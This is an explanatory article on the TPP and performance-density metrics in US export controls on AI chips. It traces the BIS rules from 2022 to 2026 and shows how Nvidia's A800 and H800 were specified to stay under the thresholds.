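# Total processing performance and performance density: the metrics in US export controls on AI chips

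## Export controls on AI chips and the numbers that describe a chip

Total processing performance (TPP) and performance density are numbers that the US government uses to decide whether a company needs permission to sell a computer chip abroad. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, wanted to restrict China's access to the computing power behind advanced artificial intelligence. That capability is hard to define in law, so BIS set limits on two things it could check: how fast a chip computes and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, stayed within the limits by slowing the exchange of data, and legally continued selling to China. According to CSET, a technology-policy research center at Georgetown University, BIS came to believe that such chips offered "nearly comparable" capability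 for training AI models. In October 2023, BIS adopted TPP and performance density.

### Licenses, lists and review policies

An export license is a government's permission to send a particular item to a buyer in another country. Most American goods don't need one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles items that have both civilian and military uses. It writes the Export Administration Regulations and decides license applications with other agencies, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act also exempts BIS from the usual requirement to publish a proposed rule and take comments before a rule takes effect, as BIS notes in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Most of the chip rules have been "interim final" rules, which the public can comment on but whose effective dates BIS has already set.

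The regulations include the Commerce Control List, whose entries describe items by their technical features. In its October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) added entry 3A090 for high-performance chips and entry 4A090 for computers and circuit boards that contain them. An exporter compares a chip's specifications with the entry to determine whether the entry covers the chip. When asked at a public briefing what definition of AI the agency had used, Kendler (2022), the official in charge of export administration, replied that the controls rest on the chip's technical parameters and are "not tied to a definition of Artificial Intelligence."

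Lawyers call a rule like this, based on a fixed and checkable number, a bright-line rule. Companies can apply it without guessing an official's opinion. The 2018 act favors such clarity, and BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) cites a passage of the act on the need for people inside and outside government to understand which items the controls cover. The drawback is that chip designers also know the number and can design chips to stay below it.

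BIS can also restrict exports in ways that depend less on a published number. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires that company to get a license. A questioner at Kendler's briefing said that Nvidia and AMD had received such letters some weeks before the October 2022 rule and had publicly named the chips affected. Kendler would not comment on the letters. BIS can also write an end-use control, which depends on what the buyer will do with the item. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), for example, requires a license when the exporter knows that the chips will go into a data center that supplies large amounts of computing power over the network to Chinese companies.

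US export controls can apply to chips that never enter the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced AI chips that US companies design. BIS covers these chips through "foreign direct product" rules, under which it claims jurisdiction over certain foreign-made goods if their makers used US technology, software or tools.

Whether a chip that falls under 3A090 can be exported also depends on the destination and the buyer. According to CSET, under the October 2023 rule BIS would probably refuse a license to ship Nvidia's H100, a powerful data-center chip, to China or to a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, but would probably approve one for a Saudi subsidiary of the French cloud company OVHcloud. Some less powerful chips qualify for a license exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. Under the exception that BIS created in 2023, a company shipping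 such a chip to China had to notify the agency at least 25 days beforehand and go through an expedited review.

Officials judge each application under a review policy that BIS has announced in advance. Under a "presumption of denial", they expect to refuse the application unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it, while "case-by-case review" has no default answer. In October 2022, BIS applied the presumption of denial to most applications and case-by-case review to those for US and allied companies' own facilities in China. Kendler said that officials applying the presumption would consider an item's non-commercial uses and the risk of its diversion to the military.

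Neither a presumption of denial nor case-by-case review guarantees a result, but the choice between them affects whether companies apply. When BIS moved some chips for China to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when denial isn't the default. A presumption of denial therefore prevents some sales by discouraging companies from applying, and a count of refused licenses doesn't include those sales.

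### The parts of an AI chip and the figures on its specification sheet

Manufacturers print the circuits of many chips onto a disc of silicon and cut it into rectangles called dies. Engineers measure die area in square millimetres, and the largest AI dies are a little over 800 mm², about the size of a big postage stamp. The finished product is a package, which may hold several dies together with stacks of memory. "Chip" can mean either the die or the package, and the two can have different TPPs. CSET points out that each die in a multi-die package has a lower TPP than the whole package, while a single die can have a higher TPP than the product it ends up in, because manufacturers often disable part of a chip's performance during testing and packaging.

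A newer manufacturing process fits more transistors, the tiny switches that perform calculations, into each square millimetre, so a chip can usually do more computing in the same area and use less energy per calculation. Performance density is based on this relationship and is calculated by dividing TPP by die area. CSET describes it as a stand-in for how advanced a chip is.

An AI chip mostly multiplies and adds. A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, stores what it has learned as a huge collection of numbers called weights. To process an input, the chip multiplies input numbers by weights and adds up the products. If the inputs are 2 and 3 and the weights are 4 and 5, the chip multiplies 2 by 4 and adds 8 to a total that starts at zero, then multiplies 3 by 5 and adds 15, for a result of 23. Each multiplication, together with the addition that follows it, is one multiply-accumulate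 operation.

A multiply-accumulate conventionally counts as two operations, so a chip that performs 100 trillion multiply-accumulates per second is rated at 200 TOPS (trillions of operations per second). FLOPS (floating-point operations per second) measures arithmetic on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation, which can represent very large and very small values. Specification sheets usually give TOPS for whole-number arithmetic and teraFLOPS (trillions of FLOPS) for floating-point arithmetic.

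A chip's speed figure is hard to interpret without its bit length, the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, while eight bits can represent only 256. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they need smaller circuits and less data traffic, and on many AI chips halving the bit length roughly doubles the speed. A chip might perform 500 TOPS at 16 bits and 1,000 at 8 bits. Multiplying speed by bit length gives 8,000 in both cases. BIS includes bit length in TPP so that a manufacturer can't change the score much just by quoting the speed for a different format.

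CSET's instructions for calculating TPP use a chip's speed on dense calculations, in which it carries out every multiplication. In a sparse calculation, the chip skips some multiplications where the weight is zero. Nvidia's recent data-center chips can skip two weights in every group of four if the developer has arranged for two of them to be zero, and Nvidia advertises the doubled speed that results. A TPP calculated from the highest speed on a specification sheet may therefore be twice the correct figure.

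A processor needs data to compute on, but its die can hold only a small part of a large model, so the weights are stored in separate memory chips called DRAM. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the processor reads from and writes to these chips. The fastest designs use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of DRAM in the same package as the processor. In the January 2026 rule, BIS defines "total DRAM bandwidth" as the combined rate, in gigabytes per second, for memory inside and outside the package.

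Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips. BIS adds up traffic in both directions over all the chip's inputs and outputs, so a link that carries 100 gigabytes per second each way counts as 200. BIS leaves out connections between chips in the same package. When a chip reaches distant memory through its interconnect, the BIS definitions keep that traffic from being counted twice. Neither kind of bandwidth is used to calculate TPP or performance density.

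### Why training, prefill and decode need different things

Training adjusts a model's weights by running large amounts of data through it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of AI development and notes that large-scale work often takes thousands of specialized chips in one cluster. Computing speed matters so much in training because a chip handles many pieces of data together. It fetches a weight from memory once and uses it in many multiplications, which keeps the arithmetic circuits busy.

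The links between chips matter because no single chip could finish training in a reasonable time, so the work is divided among many. In a common arrangement, each chip holds a copy of the model, processes its own share of the data, and calculates how the weights should change. The chips must then combine their results before the next step. When the model is too big for one chip, developers split it across several, which must exchange intermediate results within every step. If the links are slow, expensive processors sit idle. Engineers can hide some of the delay by sending one batch of results while the chip computes the next, or by dividing the model differently, so a slower link does not necessarily slow training in proportion.

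Running a finished language model places different demands on a chip. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and works in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the user's prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available at the start, so the chip can process them in parallel and use each weight many times after fetching it from memory. In the second, called decode, the chip generates the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip must fetch the weights from memory again at each step.

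An example with round numbers shows how much the two phases differ. Suppose a model has 70 billion 8-bit weights, which take up 70 gigabytes, and runs on a chip with a speed of 1,000 TOPS and a memory bandwidth of 3,500 gigabytes per second. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, two per weight.

- Prefill, for a prompt of 1,000 tokens: the arithmetic takes about 0.14 seconds and reading the weights takes 0.02. Computing speed sets the pace.
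- Decode, for one new token: the arithmetic takes about 0.00014 seconds and reading the weights still takes 0.02. Memory bandwidth sets the pace, at no more than 50 tokens per second.

Doubling the chip's computing speed would nearly halve the time for prefill but barely speed up decode. Doubling its memory bandwidth would nearly double the speed of decode. The example overstates the contrast somewhat because it has a single user. Companies that run these models serve many people at once, so each pass through the weights produces a token for each of them and requires more arithmetic. But the chip must also read a stored record of each conversation, so memory bandwidth usually remains the tighter limit. Two chips with identical TPP can therefore generate text at very different speeds.

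### What BIS said the controls were for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in the October 2022 rule that it wanted to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernization, including nuclear weapons development, and for intelligence gathering and surveillance. According to BIS, China was using advanced computing systems to speed up military planning and logistics, improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and monitor its citizens. China was also using them in autonomous systems for radar and jamming, BIS said.

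BIS chose to control the chips themselves because it doubted that anyone could reliably tell military buyers from civilian ones. China pursues a policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, and BIS argued that this makes military uses harder to identify. Kendler also said that for foundational technologies such as advanced chips, the United States would now seek "as large of a lead as possible" instead of just trying to stay some distance ahead. In the same presentation, Kendler said that BIS had drawn the measures narrowly to do the least possible harm to trade. Seeking a larger lead favors a lower numerical limit, while limiting harm to trade favors a higher one.

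BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes how chips contribute to weapons: developers train advanced AI models on advanced chips, and a military can use the models to improve the design and use of its weapons. BIS measures only the chip. Sastry and colleagues give a good reason for starting with hardware, which a government can physically withhold, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. They also say that computing power is easy to measure and verify, but BIS's later *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reports that factories can find it hard to judge a chip's performance from a design file, and that customers may misstate it.

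Limits on chip performance also match the aims of the controls only loosely. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some specialized military AI needs little computing power, and a limit on powerful chips will do little to restrict it. Once a facial-recognition system has been trained, police run it every day, and a chip that is poor for training may be good for running it. A limit could therefore seriously hinder Chinese efforts to train the largest models and still leave much of the surveillance named in the 2022 rule unaffected.

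### The rules by date

BIS has revised the controls repeatedly since 2022 and has generally tightened them, though "in fits and starts", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

| Rule | Effective date | Main change for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 21 October 2022 for the chip controls | BIS created 3A090, with limits on computing speed and interconnect bandwidth |
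| October 2023 | 17 November 2023 | BIS dropped the interconnect limit, added performance density and covered more countries |
| December 2024 | 2 December 2024; compliance with the memory controls from 31 December | BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 (two rules) | 16 January 2025 for the rule on chip factories | BIS tightened checks at chip factories and issued the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced |
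| January 2026 | 15 January 2026 | BIS moved some chips for China and Macau to case-by-case review, using TPP and memory bandwidth |
| November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | BIS required licenses for data centers that give Chinese companies significant remote computing power, and rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule |

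## What the rules say: the 2022 limit and the 2023 redefinition

### The letters of August 2022

The US government applied the first version of the chip limit to Nvidia six weeks before BIS published it. On 26 August 2022, it told the company that it needed a license, effective immediately, to export its A100 data-center chip or the forthcoming H100 to China, including Hong Kong, or to Russia. The requirement also covered Nvidia's DGX servers and any other systems containing those chips, according to the securities filing excerpted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*. Nvidia told investors that it could lose up to $400 million in sales. Fortune (2022) reported that Nvidia's Chinese customers could apply for exemptions, though the company had no assurance that the government would grant any. It also reported that AMD had to stop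 sending its top AI chip, the MI250, to China. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million, Prevent Completion of H100* reported that the requirement might keep Nvidia from finishing the H100.

According to Converge Digest, the license requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip whose peak performance and chip-to-chip communication speed both reached thresholds "roughly equivalent to the A100". Nvidia therefore knew the outline of the October rule, and that the A100 roughly marked its limit, before it knew the exact thresholds.

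### The October 2022 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security supplied the numbers on 7 October. Under the original 3A090, a chip needed a license for China if it met both of these conditions:

- Interconnect bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions over all inputs and outputs, but leaving out traffic to and from volatile memory.
- Bits × TOPS of 4,800 or more, which means the bit length of an operation times the number of trillions of operations per second, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

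3A090 covered only chips that met both conditions. A chip with ten times the A100's computing speed was exempt if its links ran at 599 gigabytes per second. A networking chip that moved terabytes per second but did little arithmetic was also exempt. BIS probably required both conditions to avoid restricting ordinary products. Gaming cards, for example, compute quickly but have slow links to other chips, and few people build training clusters out of them.

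Volatile memory, such as the DRAM that holds a model's weights, loses its contents when the power goes off. If BIS had counted memory traffic, the bandwidth condition would have excluded almost nothing, since many gaming cards exchange more than 600 gigabytes per second with their own memory. Because BIS left it out, the condition tested how well a chip works in a group, but designers could also raise memory bandwidth, the usual bottleneck in decode, without limit.

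BIS applied the bandwidth condition to chips that "have or are programmable to have" the stated rate. Slowing a chip's links with a setting that a customer could reverse therefore did not exempt the chip from the control.

BIS set out four ways a chip could meet the computing condition by reaching 4,800. The first covered ordinary processors that execute instructions, and the second covered what BIS called "primitive computational units", such as artificial neurons built directly in circuitry. The third covered analog units, which compute with continuous signals and have no bit length, so BIS multiplied their TOPS by eight. The fourth added up any combination of the other three.

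BIS assumed both figures to be "the highest value the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure", with computing speed taken for dense calculations, so an exporter did not have to measure anything. This makes the test easy to apply, because an exporter, a competitor or a customs officer can look up the same document. It also means that a manufacturer that advertises an optimistic peak speed is held to that speed under the rule.

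### The A100 and the position of the limits

Nvidia's published specifications list the A100 at 312 teraFLOPS for 16-bit numbers and 624 TOPS for 8-bit numbers. Multiplying either speed by the corresponding number of bits gives 4,992. The chip's NVLink connections to other Nvidia chips carry 600 gigabytes per second in total, and its connection to the host computer adds about 64.

So the A100 exceeded the computing limit by 4 percent, and NVLink alone matched the bandwidth limit exactly. BIS illustrated the 4,800 figure with a chip that performs 300 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, which looks like the A100's speed rounded down. BIS did not name the A100 in the control text, but the August wording described thresholds "roughly equivalent to the A100", and the limits published six weeks later were close to that chip's specifications, probably not by coincidence.

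The limit was drawn around an existing product, the A100, but covered it by a very small margin. Disabling five of the chip's 108 processor cores would have lowered its score to about 4,760, below the limit, and reduced its computing speed by less than 5 percent. Nvidia could instead keep the full computing speed and reduce the total rate of the chip's links by a little over a tenth. Either change was enough by itself, and Nvidia chose to slow the links.

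### What exporters found hard to calculate

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) reports 43 responsive comments on the October 2022 rule, covering 78 topics and including several complaints about the calculations in 3A090. One commenter pointed out that BIS had not defined "operations", the O in TOPS, and that the industry had no consistent definition. Another asked for a formula. A third noted that BIS counted "bit-manipulation operations, and/or bitwise operations", which could cover nearly any data processing, and asked what this meant for the chips in routers and switches.

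Field-programmable logic devices raised a different difficulty, because they ship as grids of general-purpose circuitry and the customer decides what they will compute. A commenter wrote that such a chip has no inherent capability for calculation or communication, so an exporter could only guess at a theoretical maximum. The commenter asked BIS to provide a practical manual or to use measures that the control list already applied to programmable devices.

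The control list already used an older measure, "adjusted peak performance", for whole computers. A commenter asked which limit applied to a computer that contained 3A090 chips. BIS replied that bits × TOPS measures a single chip, while adjusted peak performance measures many chips together, and that one machine could exceed both limits. BIS then added explicit entries for such machines.

The complaints about counting were fair, because the 2022 text can give two answers for the same chip. BIS defined the bit length of an operation as "the highest bit length of any input or output of that operation". AI chips commonly multiply 16-bit numbers and keep the running total in 32 bits to limit rounding errors, which could be counted as a 16-bit or a 32-bit operation. A chip that performs 160 teraFLOPS this way scores 2,560 if the exporter uses 16 bits and 5,120 if the exporter uses 32. If its links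 were fast enough, the chip would need a license only under the 32-bit reading.

The formula for primitive computational units had a similar problem. BIS counted 2N − 1 operations each time a unit used N inputs to update its output, and it treated every stored weight as an input. Suppose a unit multiplies each of 100 inputs by its own weight and adds up the products. This takes 100 multiplications and 99 additions, or 199 operations. Under the BIS formula, N is 200, so the count is 399.

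BIS agreed that the TOPS calculation was ambiguous. It considered publishing a practitioner's guide but, after consulting its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, decided to rewrite 3A090 to simplify the calculation instead. It rejected a broader complaint that only a handful of specialists could understand the rule. BIS also explained that it had not meant to control telecommunications equipment such as routers, and that 4A090, the entry for machines containing the chips, applies only to general-purpose computers. It gave network security appliances and DNA sequencers as examples of machines it would not classify as computers.

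BIS's reply to one comment contradicts the rule that contains it. The commenter asked how to calculate the aggregate transfer rate, which is the 600-gigabyte condition. BIS answered that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090" (an ECCN is an entry number on the control list), but the revised entry contains no such parameter. A different entry, 3A991.p, does include a lower limit of 150 gigabytes per second, but BIS controls those chips only for anti-terrorism reasons, and that control doesn't apply to China.

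The reply is probably left over from an earlier draft. The published rule has other such remnants. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) directs readers to a numbered question about China's domestic chip industry, but the question under that number concerns something else. In its April 2024 corrections, BIS acknowledged that the rule referred to a "Note 4" that the agency had deleted before publication. Exporters have to follow the control text, so the mistaken reply doesn't affect licensing in practice. But it suggests that BIS dropped the bandwidth condition late, or at least after officials had begun answering comments.

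In the same 2023 rule, BIS asked the public for technical ways to exempt chips that could not join large training clusters. Its example was a sealed group of up to 256 AI chips that could communicate freely among themselves but exchange data with anything outside the group at no more than 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. The chips would recognise one another by cryptographic signatures. This design would restrict cluster size directly, whereas the 2022 condition set a data transfer speed for each chip and did not limit the number of chips.

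### Total processing performance

The formula that replaced bits × TOPS in October 2023 is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. The 2 matches the counting on specification sheets, so an exporter can usually take the TOPS or teraFLOPS figure from the sheet and multiply it by the bit length. For the A100, 312 teraFLOPS corresponds to 156 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, and 2 × 156 × 16 is 4,992. The score is the same as before. CSET describes TPP as "extremely similar" to the 2022 measure, with more detail to help exporters comply.

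The detail removes both ambiguities described above. Only multiply-accumulates count, so no one has to decide whether shifting bits in a router is an operation. The formula for primitive computational units is gone. Bit length is now "the largest bit-length of the inputs to the multiply operation". The length of the running total no longer matters, so a chip that multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds the products in 32 bits counts as a 16-bit chip.

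If a chip supports several number formats, the exporter calculates TPP for each and uses the highest. TPP is still based on dense calculations, and BIS still assumes the highest speed the manufacturer claims. The phrase "in a manual or brochure" is now misprinted as "in annual or brochure".

Under the 2023 rewrite, a programmable device's theoretical peak still depends on what the customer builds with it, so the only practical figure to use is the one the manufacturer advertises. The new entry applies to chips with "one or more digital processing units" and has no counterpart to the 2022 provision that multiplied analog speeds by eight, so a purely analog AI chip seems to fall outside it. This matters little while such chips remain niche.

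### Performance density and the silicon that counts

Performance density is TPP divided by the applicable die area in square millimetres. BIS counts "all die area of logic dies manufactured with a process node" that uses non-planar transistors. In these transistors, the channel that carries the current stands up as a thin fin or takes some other three-dimensional shape, instead of lying flat in the surface of the silicon. CSET equates non-planar processes with those of 16 nanometres and below.

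Counting only non-planar dies prevents designers from lowering a chip's density by adding a large, cheap piece of silicon with older, planar transistors to the package. According to CSET, Assistant Secretary Kendler explained at a briefing in November 2023 that the whole area of a non-planar logic die counts, including its caches (small, fast memories built into the die). Separate memory stacks in the same package do not count, so adding high-bandwidth memory to a chip does not change its density.

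The definition does not require the counted silicon to do arithmetic. A die with huge caches and few multipliers has a low performance density, and so does a die on which the manufacturer has permanently disabled half of the multipliers. A designer can therefore lower a chip's density by leaving part of the silicon idle, at the cost of manufacturing it. BIS gives no density for a chip made entirely with planar transistors, whose applicable area is zero. Such a chip would still need a license if its TPP reached 4,800, because density does not matter at that level.

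CSET explains that exporters of products with several dies calculate both numbers at the highest level of integration, up to and including a circuit board, because the regulations define "integrated circuit" very broadly. Suppose a die has a TPP of 1,500 and an area of 750 mm², for a density of 2. No limit covers that die alone. A package with two of them has a TPP of 3,000 and the same density, so it falls under 3A090.b. A package with four has a TPP of 6,000 and falls under 3A090.a. Mounting the four dies in separate packages on one board would give the same result. If each die were on its own board in a computer, their TPPs would not be added together, because for 4A090 an exporter checks the circuits inside the computer one at a time.

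### The four thresholds

BIS divided the new 3A090 into two parts. Part a covers the chips of greatest concern, and part b covers less powerful chips that, in BIS's view, a well-resourced developer could still use to train large AI systems.

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
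| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The last row has no upper limit on TPP, so a chip with a TPP of 5,000 and a density of 4 fits both a.1 and b.2. If it is a data-center chip, the stricter treatment applies, because BIS withholds the license exception from any such chip that meets the parameters of 3A090.a.

The A100 seems to have served as a reference point again. Nvidia gives the chip's die area as 826 mm², which makes its performance density 6.04, just above the 5.92 threshold. BIS also advised chip factories to treat a customer's order as a warning sign if the chip has more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The A100 has about 54 billion transistors and uses high-bandwidth memory.

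### What remains uncontrolled

The thresholds are easier to understand as areas. Density is TPP divided by area, so a chip stays below a given density if its area is greater than its TPP divided by that density. To avoid 3A090 completely, a data-center chip needs the following.

| TPP | Density must be | Applicable die area must be |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | Anything | Anything |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | Under 3.2 | More than 500 mm² at the bottom of the range, about 750 mm² at the top |
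| 2,400 to under 4,800 | Under 1.6 | More than 1,500 mm² at the bottom, about 3,000 mm² at the top |
| 4,800 or more | No density is low enough | No area is large enough |

A standard lithography scanner, the machine that prints circuits onto silicon, exposes a field of at most 26 by 33 millimetres (858 mm²), and a single conventional die has to fit inside it. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs about 750 mm², which fits on one die. At exactly 2,400, the required area rises to more than 1,500 mm², which takes two dies. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 needs four.

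This makes 2,400 the practical ceiling for a data-center chip that avoids 3A090. Doubling the silicon from one full-sized die to two raises the permitted TPP by only 14 percent, from just under 2,400 to about 2,745. The attractive design is a single very large die with a TPP slightly below 2,400, which Nvidia later used for its H20. Such a chip has less than half the A100's density. If it is made on an equally modern process, much of the die must be used for something other than multiplication.

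The same division shows where the full license requirement ends and the lighter treatment of 3A090.b begins. To stay below a density of 5.92, a chip needs a die area of more than about 270 mm² at a TPP of 1,600 and about 811 mm² just under 4,800. The A100's die is larger than 811 mm², so an A100 with five cores disabled, at a TPP of about 4,760, would have a density of 5.76 and fall under 3A090.b. The rule is considerably tighter than in 2022, when the same modification would have freed the chip entirely, but a 5 percent cut is still enough to avoid the strictest category.

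### Why BIS chose density

BIS explained that the density limit prevents a buyer from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together match a restricted one. If a manufacturer cuts a design in half, each half has half the TPP and half the area, so the density stays the same. Splitting a chip into smaller ones can therefore bring each one under a TPP limit, but not under a density limit.

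CSET gives a complementary explanation. Officials probably wanted to lower the TPP threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 to catch smaller data-center chips. The lower threshold alone would also have caught discontinued data-center chips and consumer gaming chips, which the government did not want to control. On this account, performance density limits that side effect by separating modern chips from old ones.

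The two explanations are compatible, but CSET's shows more clearly where the protection ends. If the A100 were divided into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 and a density of 6.04, and would need a full license. If it were divided into four, each would have a TPP of 1,248. Density doesn't matter below a TPP of 1,600, so all four could be shipped freely if they sat on separate boards. BIS has made this workaround harder but still possible, since four small chips need more boards and connections than one large chip, and the software has to divide the work further. But 3A090 no longer limits the speed of the connections, so a designer of small chips in 2023 could make them as fast as engineering allowed, which the designer of a fast chip in 2022 could not.

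### Chips for data centers and chips for everything else

Whether a chip is controlled can depend on its intended use as well as its TPP and performance density. Note 2 to the new 3A090 excludes a chip if its TPP is below 4,800 and it is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". BIS wanted to avoid restricting more and more consumer products as ordinary chips improve.

Two products with identical silicon can face different license requirements. A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,000 and a density of 6.5 falls under 3A090.a and needs a full license for China, which BIS presumes it will deny. A gaming chip with the same TPP and density needs no license under 3A090.

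CSET expects BIS and company lawyers to judge whether a chip is designed or marketed for data centers partly by whether it has features specific to them, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections. They would also look at how the company promotes the chip in press releases, data sheets and other public material. Both criteria require judgment, and a company has a good deal of control over how it promotes a chip. BIS evidently saw this weakness, because it asked for comments on how to define chips not designed or marketed for data centers more specifically. The exclusion is a sensible concession to the gaming market, but it gives up some of the certainty that numerical limits were meant to provide.

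A Chinese company that obtains uncontrolled gaming cards can also install them in a data center. Note 2 depends on how the seller designed and marketed the chip, not on how the buyer uses it. BIS was relying on such chips being poorly suited to large-scale training.

### License Exception NAC and the April 2024 corrections

In 2023, BIS created a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). It is open to data-center chips in 3A090.b and to chips for other uses with a TPP of 4,800 or more, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card. BIS said the notification would let it and other agencies evaluate the national security risk of a sale. It expected 3,000 notifications a year, at about 19 minutes of paperwork each, and only 200 additional license applications.

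The Bureau of Industry and Security described the procedure in more detail in April 2024. The exporter submits the chip's TPP and performance density, along with a data sheet or similar document that shows how the company designed and marketed the chip. Officials may tell the exporter within the next 25 calendar days that a license is necessary. If they have not contacted the exporter, the agency's tracking system displays on the twenty-fifth day either a confirmation number, which the exporter enters in the customs filing, or a notice that the exporter must apply for a license. A lapse in government funding, a catastrophic event or a computer failure lasting several days suspends the 25-day count.

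One notification can cover repeated shipments of the same product to the same customer, up to a total quantity and value that the exporter may estimate in advance. The exporter must still have a written purchase order before each shipment.

A company can use TPP and performance density to calculate exactly whether its chip qualifies for a notification, which gets a quick official review. Officials decide the outcome at their discretion, and CSET noted in 2023 that the standard for reviewing notifications was unknown.

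In the same April 2024 document, BIS limited NAC to shipments that require notification, which are those to China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo, and to companies headquartered there, wherever they operate. It moved shipments to the remaining countries into a companion exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, which requires no notice. BIS also changed its end-use controls so that officials would judge applications for less sensitive items case by case instead of presuming denial. These items are the chips in 3A090 and products containing them, except data-center items that meet 3A090.a.

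In a correction that took effect on 4 April 2024, BIS left the formulas and thresholds unchanged but closed a gap in their coverage. In October 2023 it had written an entry for computers containing 3A090.a chips but inadvertently left blank the matching entry, 4A090.b, for computers containing 3A090.b chips. From November 2023 until the correction, the new limits applied to a 3A090.b chip shipped alone, but 4A090 did not cover a general-purpose computer built around the same chip.

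## What chipmakers built: product specifications against the limits

Under the BIS rules, a chip's score depends on the highest speed its manufacturer claims, so a data sheet is close to direct evidence of whether the chip needs a license. It is weaker evidence of how fast the chip runs in practice. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) points out that Nvidia's computing figures assume a "boost" clock speed that a chip can hold only briefly before it overheats. A data sheet also doesn't explain why a company chose a particular figure, and company filings, public statements and launch dates are better evidence of that.

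### The A800 and H800

Nvidia confirmed on 7 November 2022, a month after BIS published its first limits, that it was selling a new chip called the A800 in China. Lee (2022) reported in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* that at least two Chinese server makers were already offering the chip, one in a product it had previously promoted with the A100. A distributor's website listed the A800's link speed as 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100. Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". Reprogramming mattered because the 2022 rule also covered chips that a customer could reprogram to reach 600 gigabytes per second.

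Nvidia said that production of the A800 had begun in the third quarter, which ended in September on the ordinary calendar and in October in Nvidia's financial year. Production therefore started no more than about three weeks after the rule came out, and possibly before. An advanced chip takes months to manufacture, so Nvidia had no time to design a new die. It had known the outline of the limits since the letter of 26 August, and it evidently took the A100 and restricted the links. An analyst quoted by Lee thought the A800 looked like "a repackaged A100 GPU", and Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the chips inside the A800 and H800 as basically identical to the originals.

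The A800 kept the A100's computing speed. Nvidia's data sheet for a workstation version of the A800 lists "peak tensor performance" of 623.8 teraFLOPS, which is the A100's speed for 16-bit numbers with sparsity. The dense speed is half that, 311.9 teraFLOPS, which gives a TPP of 4,990. Both chips were therefore over the computing limit of 4,800, and only the A800's slower links made it legal to sell.

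The H800 followed on 21 March 2023. Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* reported that the cloud divisions of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using it. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia tweaks flagship chips to skip China’s export ban* (2023) reported that Nvidia would not say how the H800 differed from the H100, but called the 800 series "fully compliant with export control regulations". A Chinese industry source quoted in the same story said the H800's links ran at about half the H100's speed.

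Nvidia's H100 data sheet lists a link speed of 900 gigabytes per second for the SXM version, which plugs into a specialized server board, and 600 for the version on an ordinary PCIe expansion card. The distributor Integral System lists the PCIe version of the H800 at 400, with the same number of processor cores and the same memory as the H100. The SXM version of the H800 is also usually listed at 400, a cut of a little over half from the SXM H100.

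The H800 exposed the weakness of the 2022 rule much more than the A800 did. Nvidia advertises the SXM version of the H100 at 3,958 teraFLOPS for 8-bit numbers with sparsity. Halving that for dense calculations and multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, which is also the H800's TPP. So Nvidia needed a license to sell China the A100, with a TPP of 4,992, but not the newer H800, which had more than three times the TPP but slower links.

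Nvidia also cut the H800's 64-bit performance, although 3A090 did not require it to. Integral System lists the H800 card at 0.8 teraFLOPS for 64-bit numbers, while the H100 card reaches 51 on its fastest circuits. AI developers rarely need numbers that long, but scientists who simulate weather or nuclear explosions do. Nvidia probably made the cut because of another part of the October 2022 rule, in which BIS restricted exports for use in Chinese supercomputers. BIS defined these partly as machines that reach 100 petaFLOPS at 64 bits or 200 petaFLOPS at 32 bits within a certain volume (a petaFLOPS is a thousand teraFLOPS). About 2,000 H100 cards would reach the 64-bit figure. With H800 cards, a customer would reach the 32-bit figure first, at about 4,200 cards. The cut would thus have roughly doubled the size of cluster that a Chinese customer could build before the supercomputer restriction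 applied. This explanation is an inference, since Nvidia declined to describe the differences between the cards.

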